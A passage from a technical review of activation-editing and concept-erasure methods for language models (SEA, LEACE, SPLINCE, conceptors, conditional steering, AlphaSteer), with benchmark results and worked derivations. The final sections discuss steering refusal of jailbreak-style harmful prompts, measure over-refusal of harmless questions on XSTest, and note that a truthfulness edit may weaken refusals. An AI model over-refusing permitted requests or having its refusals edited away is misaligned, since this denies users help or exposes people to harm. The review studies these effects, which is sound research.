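The effect of the non-linear edit also carried over to CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. The rate fell from 64.16 to 57.96 per cent, a drop of 6.2 points that the paper's text gives as 7 per cent. The linear edit left it at 64.10. A model with no preference would score 50, but so would one too damaged to tell the sentences apart, and the loss on HellaSwag makes some damage likely. For race and colour, the rate fell from 53.15 to 45.47 per cent, which is slightly further from 50 than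 before. Damage does not easily explain that result, because the edited model favoured the less stereotyped sentences. For age, the rate rose from 75.82 to 78.02 per cent.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations for truthfulness and bias and computed a single edit from them. They write that it improved both, but with the linear version MC1 was 36.84, one question below the unedited model, and BBQ accuracy rose only from 43.02 to 43.17 per cent. The non-linear version kept most of its gain on BBQ, at 54.44 per cent, but improved MC1 by only one question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two goals need edits that differ in direction and size. SEA's ranking may add to the problem, because in a pooled matrix the dataset whose activations vary more can push the other's directions below the threshold.

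### Later tests on other models

Xenos and colleagues included SEA among six baselines in October 2026. They tried to make three newer models express personality traits, emotions and topics such as fishing, and a language model rated the results. For personality and emotion, they reported the highest rating among the strengths that kept the text fluent and relevant. The ratings below run from 0 to 100. "Mean difference" is ordinary additive steering with a difference of means.

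| Model | Personality: unedited | SEA | Mean difference | Emotion: unedited | SEA | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7 | 68.3 | 77.2 | 19.7 | 20.9 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.7 | 61.7 | 77.2 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 78.9 |

SEA barely changed the ratings, although the models could express the emotions under additive steering. SEA raised the topic score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.15 to 0.23 on Qwen3 and from 0.17 to 0.24 on Gemma 2. Part of that gain may be luck, because Xenos and colleagues chose the best strength for each topic using the same prompts on which they reported the score. In their printed examples for a topic, a personality trait and a TruthfulQA question, Qwen3 produced exactly the same text with SEA as without it. In 20-turn conversations, the share of SEA's replies that were fluent and on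 topic fell from 2 per cent to zero.

These tests do not suit SEA, however, because they require a concept to appear where there is no reason for it, such as anger in a story about sorting laundry. SEA reweights what an activation already contains, and doubling a component near zero leaves it near zero. Additive steering can add as much of a direction as the editor chooses. Qiu and colleagues designed SEA to filter behaviour that a model already shows, so a fair test would use cases where that behaviour is present before editing.

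In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on Llama 3 8B. When they tried to turn left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, SEA raised the success rate only from 12.0 to 12.4 per cent, while additive steering with a difference of means reached 45.6 per cent. When they tried to make replies to malicious prompts safer, SEA raised the share of safe replies from 74.0 to 78.7 per cent, about as much as two additive methods, which reached 77.3 and 79.1 per cent. These results support the defence of SEA. A third test, in which the model divided money between itself and a partner, fits that defence less well. SEA strengthened all four social traits measured, including two that were weak in the unedited model, but on average by much less than additive steering did.

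On TruthfulQA, where SEA has something to filter, the two groups got different results. Both tested Gemma 2 9B and used the same pair of evaluators to count answers that were true and informative. Xenos and colleagues found that SEA raised the share of such answers from 79.5 to 79.7 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues found a rise from 58.5 to 74.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues' lower starting point left more room for improvement, but the set-ups also differed. Wang and colleagues searched over the thresholds and numbers of layers that Qiu and colleagues had used. Xenos and colleagues fixed one layer in each model and varied only how far to move from the original activation towards the edited one. Their low scores for SEA may therefore reflect this simplified version more than the method as Qiu and colleagues ran it.

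Wang and colleagues report the best results for SEA so far. They computed the projections from half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other half, which is easier than transferring from HaluEval. The share of true and informative answers rose from 56.7 to 87.3 per cent on LLaMA-2 7B and from 70.6 to 83.5 on Qwen2.5 7B. It rose by less than four points on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and fell from 27.9 to 27.1 on Gemma 2 2B.

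Most of the improvement on LLaMA-2 came from answering more questions. True answers rose from 93.7 to 98.2 per cent, but informative ones rose from 63.0 to 89.1, and refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5 to 7.6. In the original experiment, which used HaluEval demonstrations, the same model gave slightly fewer informative answers after editing. Both edits aimed at truthfulness, but they had opposite effects on how often the model gave informative answers. The different demonstrations are one likely reason. Another is that Wang and colleagues may have used a stronger edit, since they describe SEA as editing the residual stream, while the original changes only the MLP outputs.

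### Behaviours that nobody checked

The experiments measured the target behaviour, and Qiu and colleagues also measured general ability. No experiment tested whether a closely related behaviour, chosen in advance, survived the edit, which is necessary to show that suppression is selective. There are also no results for the truthfulness edit on BBQ or the bias edit on TruthfulQA, although both tests were available.

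The edit that reduced refusals on LLaMA-2 removed some unhelpful evasions, but it might also make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested malicious prompts, but with a separate edit built for safety. A truthfulness edit could also interfere with the model's ability to describe false beliefs. A model that no longer claims that fortune cookies come from China should still be able to report that many people think they do.

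The bias experiments did not test selectivity on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the passage does not say which person is meant and "unknown" is the right answer. Qiu and colleagues used only the questions with enough information to answer, and their positive demonstrations always ended with a name. The squared-exponential edit then cut "unknown" answers by more than half. On the ambiguous questions, the same change would make the model choose a person when the passage gives no basis for choosing, which is the behaviour BBQ was designed to detect.

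## Can a projection erase one concept exactly and leave another intact?

SEA doesn't let an editor specify a concept to preserve. Concept erasure, the older line of research that includes spectral attribute removal, starts instead from examples scored for the unwanted concept. One recent method, SPLINCE, also uses scores for a concept to keep. It can reduce the activations' covariance with the unwanted concept to exactly zero without changing their covariance with the other concept, unless the two concepts share a direction. The closer the two directions are, the more the edit has to stretch other parts of the activation. A model can also behave differently after the edit even if the covariance with the kept concept is unchanged.

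### When is a concept linearly guarded?

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call a concept linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it from the edited vectors more accurately than a rule based only on how common each label is. If 60 per cent of the biographies in a collection describe men, a linear classifier for gender should do no better than always answering "man". *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses information rather than accuracy, and defines a concept as guarded if access to the vectors lowers the best classifier's loss by less than some small amount.

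Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear guardedness is equivalent to every class having the same average activation.

If the two class averages are equal, a linear classifier's average output is the same for men and women, because its average output for a class is its output at the class average. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a set of outputs is at least as high as the loss at their mean. The classifier would therefore do at least as well by guessing that average output for every biography.

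If the class averages differ, a linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess. Giving the constant classifier a small weight along the difference between the averages raises its output more, on average, for one class than for the other. This lowers the loss, so the concept is not guarded.

Equal averages are in turn equivalent to zero covariance. If z is 1 for members of a class and 0 for everyone else, then

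Cov(x, z) = (share of examples in the class) × (class average − overall average)

These covariances, one column per class, make up the cross-covariance matrix Σxz. An edit that replaces x with Px replaces Σxz with PΣxz. A projection therefore guards the concept if and only if

PΣxz = 0

This means every column of Σxz must lie in the kernel of P, the set of vectors that P sends to zero. Checking this doesn't require training a classifier.

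The proof covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose one group has activations −1, −1 and 2 and another has 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss, would learn a weight of zero. But the rule "negative means the first group" is right for four of the six. A linear rule chosen for its accuracy could therefore still beat a constant guess on a guarded concept.

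Guardedness also applies to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be guarded across all biographies but still be readable within the nurses' biographies alone. In their experiments on profession, they therefore trained each classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

### From dozens of projections to one

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what remains. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

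One round of deleting a classifier's direction is rarely enough, because that direction is usually not the difference of means. In the earlier example of reading and steering, the means differed by (2, 1), but the best classifier pointed along (0.5, 4). Deleting the classifier's direction leaves a difference of (1.85, −0.23), which is 83 per cent as long as before, and the next classifier will use it. Deleting (2, 1) instead makes the means equal in one step.

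*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses this shortcut, called mean projection. A single projection guarded gender about as well as the iterative method and disturbed the rest of the space less, judging by the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. The iterative method scored better on one test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after it had already guarded gender. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the method was removing subtler traces of bias.

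Spectral attribute removal extends mean projection to concepts with more than two classes. Belrose and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically the same when the concept has only two classes. Deleting every direction of the cross-covariance matrix guarantees guardedness, which earlier users of the method had observed but not proved.

For a concept with many classes, LEACE deletes far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. Belrose and colleagues, who developed LEACE, used both methods to erase part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per activation. They used 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, the most that the averages of 18 classes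 can span once the overall average is subtracted.

### Why LEACE whitens the activations

Mean projection and spectral removal are both orthogonal projections, but guardedness does not require orthogonality. The condition PΣxz = 0 determines what the projection must send to zero, but not where it sends everything else. Among the maps that satisfy this condition, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the original and edited activations.

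Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-coordinate vector. The first coordinate x₁ and the concept z are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The second coordinate is their sum, x₂ = x₁ + z.

| x₁ | z | Original | Orthogonal deletion | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
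| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only the second coordinate covaries with the concept, so orthogonal deletion sets that coordinate to zero. But half of its variance comes from x₁, which is unrelated to z. LEACE subtracts only z and leaves x₁ in place. Both edits remove z completely, but the average squared change is 2 for orthogonal deletion and 1 for LEACE.

The general formula is

x' = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

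Here μ is the average activation, and W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz, which are the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE centres and whitens the activation, isolates the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it from the activation.

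Whitening matters because perpendicular directions in the original space can still be correlated, as x₁ and x₂ are. After whitening, perpendicular and uncorrelated mean the same thing, so the projection removes only what is correlated with the concept.

For a concept with a single numerical score, the formula reduces to

x' = x − c(g·(x − μ))

where c is the covariance of the activations with the score. The vector g contains the weights of a least-squares regression that predicts the score from the activations, scaled so that g·c = 1. LEACE measures the concept along g and subtracts it along c, whereas orthogonal deletion uses c for both. In the example, c = (0, 1) and g = (−1, 1), so LEACE computes x₂ − x₁, which is exactly z, and subtracts it from the second coordinate.

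### The cost of keeping a second direction

LEACE minimises the total change to an activation, with no special protection for any concept. To protect one, an editor needs a projection that keeps its direction u exactly as well as deleting the unwanted direction v:

Pu = u and Pv = 0

For example, the unit vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. In two dimensions, the only linear map that erases v and leaves u unchanged is the oblique projection with rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 0).

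| Vector | After orthogonal deletion of v | Length | After oblique projection | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| v = (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (1.67, 0) | 1.67 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 | (−1.33, 0) | 1.33 |

Orthogonal deletion shrinks u to 60 per cent of its length and changes its direction. The oblique projection leaves u unchanged but can lengthen other vectors by a factor of up to 5/3, as it does with (0.6, −0.8).

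The oblique projection works perfectly for activations that contain only the two concepts, turning 2u + 3v into 2u. But other variation in the plane can change the component along u. The vector (0, 1) has no component along u before the edit and a component of −1.33 along it afterwards. If a third concept lay in that direction, the edit would mix it into the concept the editor wanted to keep. With thousands of dimensions, a projection can leave everything perpendicular to the plane unchanged, but it cannot avoid stretching some vectors within the plane.

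The size of the stretch depends only on the cosine between the two directions, ρ. Consider the vector u − ρv, which is what remains of u after subtracting its component along v. Its length is √(1 − ρ²). The projection keeps u and deletes v, so it turns u − ρv into u, which has length 1. Any projection that meets both requirements must therefore stretch this vector by

1/√(1 − ρ²)

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves this bound and shows that a projection can attain it. The factor is 1.67 at a cosine of 0.8, as in the example. It rises to 2.9 at 0.94, the highest cosine Mittal and colleagues found between the workplace values they studied, and to 7.1 at 0.99.

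If the cosine between u and v is 1, the two directions are identical, so no projection P can satisfy both Pu = u and Pv = 0. If the cosine is −1, v is −u, and erasing one also erases the other. Samanta and colleagues built a toy network with two features that point in opposite directions like this, and no linear edit can separate them.

An editor might settle for approximate answers to avoid the stretching. Let δ be the error in keeping u, ε the length of v that survives, and K the largest stretch allowed. Samanta and colleagues show that

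δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the cosine between u and v is 0.99, and an edit must delete v completely without more than doubling any vector's length. The error in u is at least 0.72, so the edit mostly fails to preserve it. The bound is much looser at lower cosines. At 0.8, an edit can delete v and preserve u exactly if it is allowed to stretch vectors to 1.67 times their length.

### How SPLINCE finds the projection

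Floris Holstege, Shauli Ravfogel and Bram Wouters introduced SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They replace the single directions u and v with cross-covariances. If z is the unwanted concept and y is the one to keep, the projection must satisfy

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

The kernel constraint on the left is the condition for linear guardedness. The range constraint on the right requires the edit to leave Σxy unchanged, so Σxy must lie in the range of P, the set of vectors P can produce. When activations have thousands of coordinates, many projections satisfy both constraints. Holstege and colleagues prove that exactly one of them changes the activations least, and SPLINCE computes it without iterative training.

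If each concept has a single score, the solution looks like LEACE with a different way of measuring the unwanted concept. Let b be the covariance of the activations with the score to keep, and c, as before, their covariance with the unwanted one. Then

x' = x − c(g·(x − μ)), with g proportional to Σ⁻¹(c − λb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The number λ makes g·b equal zero, and the scale of g makes g·c equal one. Applying the edit to the two covariance vectors shows why it works. It turns c into c − c = 0 and leaves b as it was, because g does not respond to b at all. If the activations are already white and centred, with c = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (1, 0), the formula gives g = (0, 1.67) and reproduces the oblique projection in the table.

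Concepts with several labels need the matrix version, P = I − W⁺EW. W whitens the activation. E then keeps the directions that covary with z and sends to zero those that covary with y and everything perpendicular to both sets. W⁺ maps the result back to the original space, and subtracting it from the activation removes z, preserves y and leaves the rest unchanged.

SPLINCE assumes that the two sets of directions do not intersect after whitening. If a vector were in both sets, the kernel constraint would require the projection to send it to zero, while the range constraint would require the projection to leave it unchanged. With single scores, the sets intersect only if c and b lie on the same line, and then no g can satisfy both g·c = 1 and g·b = 0. Exact overlap is unlikely in real data, so the formula will nearly always return an answer, even when the two concepts are too close to separate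 safely.

The angle after whitening gives a useful warning. With single scores, the average squared change that SPLINCE makes is LEACE's multiplied by

1/(1 − r²)

where r is the cosine between c and b after whitening. If r is zero, the two methods make the same edit, because LEACE happens to preserve the second concept anyway. At 0.8, protection makes the average squared change 2.8 times as large, and at 0.99 about 50 times. An editor can compute r before changing anything in the model.

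### Preserving factual gender in Llama 2

Holstege and colleagues tested whether the three erasers could remove stereotypical gender and keep factual gender, measuring how strongly a model relied on each. On Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE reduced reliance on stereotypical gender from 3.59 to 0.79. Reliance on factual gender varied widely between methods.

| Edit | Reliance on factual gender | Change |
|---|---|---|
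| None | 15.71 | |
| SPLINCE | 24.27 | +54% |
| LEACE | 12.14 | −23% |
| Spectral removal | 5.90 | −62% |

Spectral removal drops a perpendicular component and loses most of the factual signal, while LEACE allows for correlations and loses less, which is consistent with the geometry. SPLINCE is the only one of the three that did not weaken the factual signal. It also did better than the protected edit of Limisiewicz and colleagues, which cut the factual weight by more than a third.

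But SPLINCE also changed the effect of factual gender, raising the model's reliance on it by about half, so LEACE ended up closer to the original value. The increase may help a model that tends to ignore the stated gender, but selective suppression requires the other concept's effect to stay the same.

The increase does not contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee covers covariance and the increase is in reliance. Reliance is usually measured as a weight in a regression that includes both gender scores, as in the experiment by Limisiewicz and colleagues, so it depends on both covariances. Suppose the two scores each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and a model's preference for "he" is a linear function of the activation. Before the edit, the preference has a covariance of 1 with factual gender and 0.8 with the stereotype. SPLINCE keeps the first covariance at 1 and reduces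 the second to 0.

| | Covariance with factual gender | Covariance with stereotype | Factual weight | Stereotype weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

The factual weight rises by two thirds although the covariance has not changed, and the stereotype weight becomes negative rather than zero. Words with a male factual gender also tend to be stereotypically male, so a preference that follows factual gender can have zero covariance with the stereotype only if it gives the stereotype a negative weight. This may explain part of the increase in Llama 2. It also means that removing a model's reliance on a stereotype is a slightly different problem from removing its covariance with the stereotype, which is what SPLINCE does.

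Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier erasers on Winobias, a test of whether models match pronouns to people by stereotype, and on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. In both, they tried to remove the protected attribute with little damage to the main task.

### Refitted classifiers and frozen models

For some uses, the choice between the three methods makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that all erasers with the same kernel give the same predictions if someone then refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Spectral removal with all of its directions, LEACE and SPLINCE have the same kernel because each deletes only the columns of Σxz.

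The two-dimensional example shows why. Deleting v leaves one dimension, so each activation becomes a single number. Orthogonal deletion leaves 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, measured along the direction (0.6, −0.8). The oblique projection leaves x₁ − (4/3)x₂, measured along u, which is the same number multiplied by 5/3. A refitted classifier can make identical predictions by using a weight three fifths as large. In more dimensions, an invertible linear map converts one eraser's output into another's, and the classifier's weights can compensate for that map.

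With regularisation, the scale and direction of the remaining information do matter, because the classifier needs larger weights to use a signal that the eraser has shrunk, and regularisation penalises large weights. SPLINCE may therefore have an advantage in this setting. The theorem also implies that if a linear classifier does better with SPLINCE than with LEACE on data such as Bias in Bios, the gain must come from regularisation or from not refitting the classifier, since both methods retain the same amount of linear information.

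Activation editing leaves the model's weights fixed, and the later layers were trained with the kept concept in its original place and at its original strength. They cannot learn to multiply by three fifths to undo a stretch, so two erasers with the same kernel can have very different effects, as the Llama 2 results show. Shao and colleagues warned of the same difficulty in 2022, writing that feeding edited vectors to a classifier without retraining it could harm performance.

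Refitting also has risks. Using the Bias in Bios dataset, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's final activations and then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly.

| | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
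| LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered less than one point of accuracy and reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias. This can happen because linear guardedness makes a linear classifier's average output the same for women and men overall, but not necessarily for female and male surgeons. The gap is measured between women and men in the same profession.

If two concepts overlap too much for a projection to erase only one, it may help to separate them first. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure overlap as the share of one concept's predictability that is lost when LEACE erases another. They then learn a transformation of the activations that reduces the overlap, and run an existing eraser on the result. This raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 21.89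 points on average, and left about as much of the unwanted concept as before. The approach suits classifiers that can be trained on the transformed activations, but a frozen language model would have to process them with weights fitted to the original ones.

### Erasing a concept inside the network

At a model's last layer, only a normalisation step and a linear map separate the edited activation from the token scores, so a preserved covariance has a good chance of carrying through to the output. At a middle layer, neither guardedness nor a preserved covariance guarantees what the non-linear layers above will compute, and those layers may still recover the erased concept.

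Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model filled in missing words. With nullspace projection, the harm peaked at layer 6. LEACE did little harm until layer 8, and its largest effect came at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 was probably damage from nullspace projection deleting hundreds of dimensions, most of which had little to do with part of speech. Such damage could mislead researchers into thinking that the model uses part of speech in its middle layers.

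They also erased part of speech from every layer of larger models. Fitting each eraser to the unedited model may not work, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. They therefore went one layer at a time, from first to last, fitting an eraser, applying it, and computing the next layer from the edited activations. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. "Random" means deleting the same number of random directions, and "word frequency" is a model that ignores context.

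| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | Spectral removal | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and that spectral removal does more collateral damage than LEACE. The second conclusion is better supported. Spectral removal made all seven tested models predict worse than a baseline that uses only word frequency, and LEACE did the same to three of the four Pythia models. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use word frequency, so some of this loss must come from other damage. The random control does not rule out such damage, because a few random directions out of thousands probably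 carry much less of the activations' variance than the part-of-speech directions do.

In early experiments, the stretching from LEACE's oblique projection also made activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models, until the output was no longer a number. Spectral removal never caused this, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by taking a weighted average of the two maps, with just enough weight on the orthogonal one to stop the total variance from growing. The average still erases the concept, because both maps send Σxz to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

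Applying this repair to SPLINCE would break its guarantee, because the orthogonal map does not preserve Σxy. In the two-dimensional example, an equal blend of the orthogonal and oblique projections would reduce the largest stretch from 1.67 to 1.20, but it would also shrink the direction the editor wants to keep to 72 per cent of its length.

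## Do better-chosen directions and conditional edits do less damage?

SPLINCE can protect a named concept, but it applies the same map to every activation and may stretch other variation. Researchers have tried to limit such damage by filtering unrelated concepts out of a direction, editing only the inputs that need it, and keeping edited activations close to those the model normally produces. In tests by their developers, most of these refinements did less harm than plain steering, and a few did much less while affecting the target about as much. However, they usually rely on examples to determine what to protect, and the protection is weaker for anything unlike those examples.

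### Filtering other concepts out of a direction

If most of the positive examples used to compute a difference-of-means direction happen to be about sport, adding the direction will also push the model towards sport. In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues introduced contrastive covariance steering, which uses examples of many other concepts to filter out such accidental associations.

The method starts with a displacement δ, the target concept's average activation minus the average for all the concepts, m. It then computes a scatter matrix S for each concept, which is the mean of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over that concept's activations. Scatter is large along a direction if the activations vary along it or if their average lies far from m. The next step subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target:

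A = S(target) − r × mean S(others)

The eigenvectors of A are the perpendicular directions that A only stretches, shrinks or flips, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which A scales its eigenvector. The target scatters most, compared with the other concepts, along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The method projects δ onto the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors to get the steering vector.

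For example, suppose the first coordinate carries the concept, the second carries the topic, and lopsided examples give δ = (1, 2). If the target's activations have a variance of 1 around their own average in each coordinate, S(target) has rows (2, 2) and (2, 5). Suppose the other concepts scatter by 0.5 along the first coordinate and 8 along the second. With k = 1, the steering vector depends on r as follows.

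| r | Direction of the steering vector | Cosine with the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.93, 0.36) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.10 |

The filter works here because the other concepts' examples cover many topics. If they were all about one topic, they would vary little along the second coordinate, and the filter would let the topic through.

Xenos and colleagues tested the idea by skewing the training data towards one topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, which they also used for the topic scores in their comparison with SEA, and sorted the prompts into five topic groups. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group. Steering with the unfiltered δ scored 0.565 out of 2 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set, a drop of 46 per cent. The filtered vector,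 which was made without topic labels, scored 0.543 with the skewed set, or 88 per cent of its score with the natural mix. Using labels to delete the topic direction gave 0.583.

The cosine with the planted topic was 0.849 for the unfiltered vector and 0.071 for the filtered one, so at equal strength the unfiltered vector pushed activations about twelve times as far towards the topic.

In the main experiments, the method beat all six other activation-editing methods on three models and four kinds of target. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

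| | TruthfulQA | AxBench (0–2) | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of the six rivals | 85.7 | 0.53 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Some of the margin came from choosing k and r separately for each concept. When both were fixed, the method still beat every competing method in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19. A plain instruction in the prompt worked better on AxBench for all three models.

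Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies from five methods for concept, fluency and relevance. These people ranked the methods in the same order as the language model that rated the outputs, so the ranking does not depend on using that model as the rater. Both the people and the model gave contrastive covariance steering an average of 1.01. The next best method got 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other.

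This is good evidence for cleaner directions, but weaker evidence for selective suppression. The method filters the steering vector, not the activation, so it doesn't remove anything the activation already contains. The experiments also tried to make models express a concept, whereas suppression would mean subtracting the vector. Finally, listing a concept among the others doesn't guarantee that it will be preserved, because the formula averages their scatter, so with 20 other concepts, each has a weight of only r/20.

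### Damping directions instead of deleting them

A conceptor is a matrix that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, instead of keeping or deleting it outright. Conceptors were first a tool for recurrent networks, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applied them to language models. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, extended the approach. If σ is the average squared activation along one of the main directions in a concept's examples, that direction gets the weight

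σ / (σ + 1/α²)

The editor chooses α, called the aperture. At α = 10, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99 per cent of its strength, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half, and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps 1 per cent.

Subtracting every weight from 1 gives a matrix that damps the concept instead. An editor can combine the two kinds to keep concept A while suppressing concept B. Where the two concepts share a direction with weights a and b, the combined weight is

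1 / (1/a + 1/(1 − b) − 1)

A direction with a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B ends up with a weight of 0.82, but one with 0.9 for both ends up with 0.10. Suppressing B therefore also suppresses most of what A shares with it.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this combination on Gemma 2 2B with multiple-choice questions about political priorities. Each question had one answer that fitted both concepts being tested, two that fitted only one each, and one that was neutral. When they kept abortion and suppressed LGBTQ rights, the probability of the abortion-only answer rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the LGBTQ-only answer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Both probabilities moved as intended in this direct test of suppressing one concept while keeping a related one.

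Keeping sentiment while suppressing politics raised the sentiment-only answer from 0.27 to 0.33 but left the politics-only answer near 0.28. Most of the gain came from the neutral answer, so the edit strengthened one concept without clearly weakening the other. The experiment covered only these two pairs in one small model, and the results are for each method's best setting.

Conceptors broke the model's output less often than additive steering did. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as broken if it more than doubled the average length of the replies, which usually meant repetitive text. Conceptors broke 13 per cent of settings when the researchers mixed the damped activation with the original and 38 per cent when they replaced the original. Additive steering broke 30 per cent when they added a difference of means and 58 per cent when they added the average activation itself,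 an unusually crude baseline.

The damping can be less gradual than the formula suggests. At α = 10, the conceptor's weights in the two Gemma models added up to between 196 and 199, and the 200 training sentences could span at most 200 directions. The conceptor therefore kept almost everything the sentences spanned, including their grammar and topics, and dropped everything else. A suppressing conceptor with the same aperture would delete nearly all of that shared material.

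### Editing only some inputs

Conditional activation steering uses a detector to choose which inputs to edit, so it cannot harm the inputs it leaves alone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) computes a condition vector c from examples of inputs to edit and inputs to leave alone. As the model runs, the method measures the cosine between an activation h and its projection onto c. If the cosine passes a threshold, the method adds the usual steering vector from then on. Otherwise, the model runs unedited.

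"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" describes a method for making models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It adds a refusal vector only when a detector classifies a request as harmful. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0 to 2.2 per cent. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. Adding the same vector without the detector increased refusals of both kinds of request.

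With conditional edits, the damage depends on the detector's mistakes. Lee and colleagues also built detectors for single subjects and found that they worked better for subjects that differed more in meaning from the others. Restricting a model to one subject worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are harder to tell apart from neighbouring subjects.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the detector with a matrix Δ that computes a different addition for each activation:

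h' = h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to a refusal direction for prompts that try to trick the model into harmful answers. To keep Δh small on ordinary prompts, they record activations from those prompts and find the directions in which the activations have almost no component. These directions approximate the null space of the ordinary activations, and Δ responds only to them. They then use regression to fit Δ to the harmful prompts.

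Suppose activations have two coordinates, the second is zero for all ordinary activations, and Δ adds the refusal direction multiplied by the second coordinate. An ordinary activation of (3, 0) doesn't change, and a harmful prompt's activation of (2, 1) gets the full refusal direction. But a new kind of harmless prompt with an activation of (1, 1) gets it too.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

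| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | XSTest questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Refusal direction added to every input | 100% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Conditional steering | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |

AlphaSteer was about as effective as steering every input and barely lowered scores on the other tests. XSTest also measures the kind of closely related behaviour that most studies leave out. The share of XSTest questions answered fell by only 1.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.8 on Gemma 2 9B, so the result holds on those models too.

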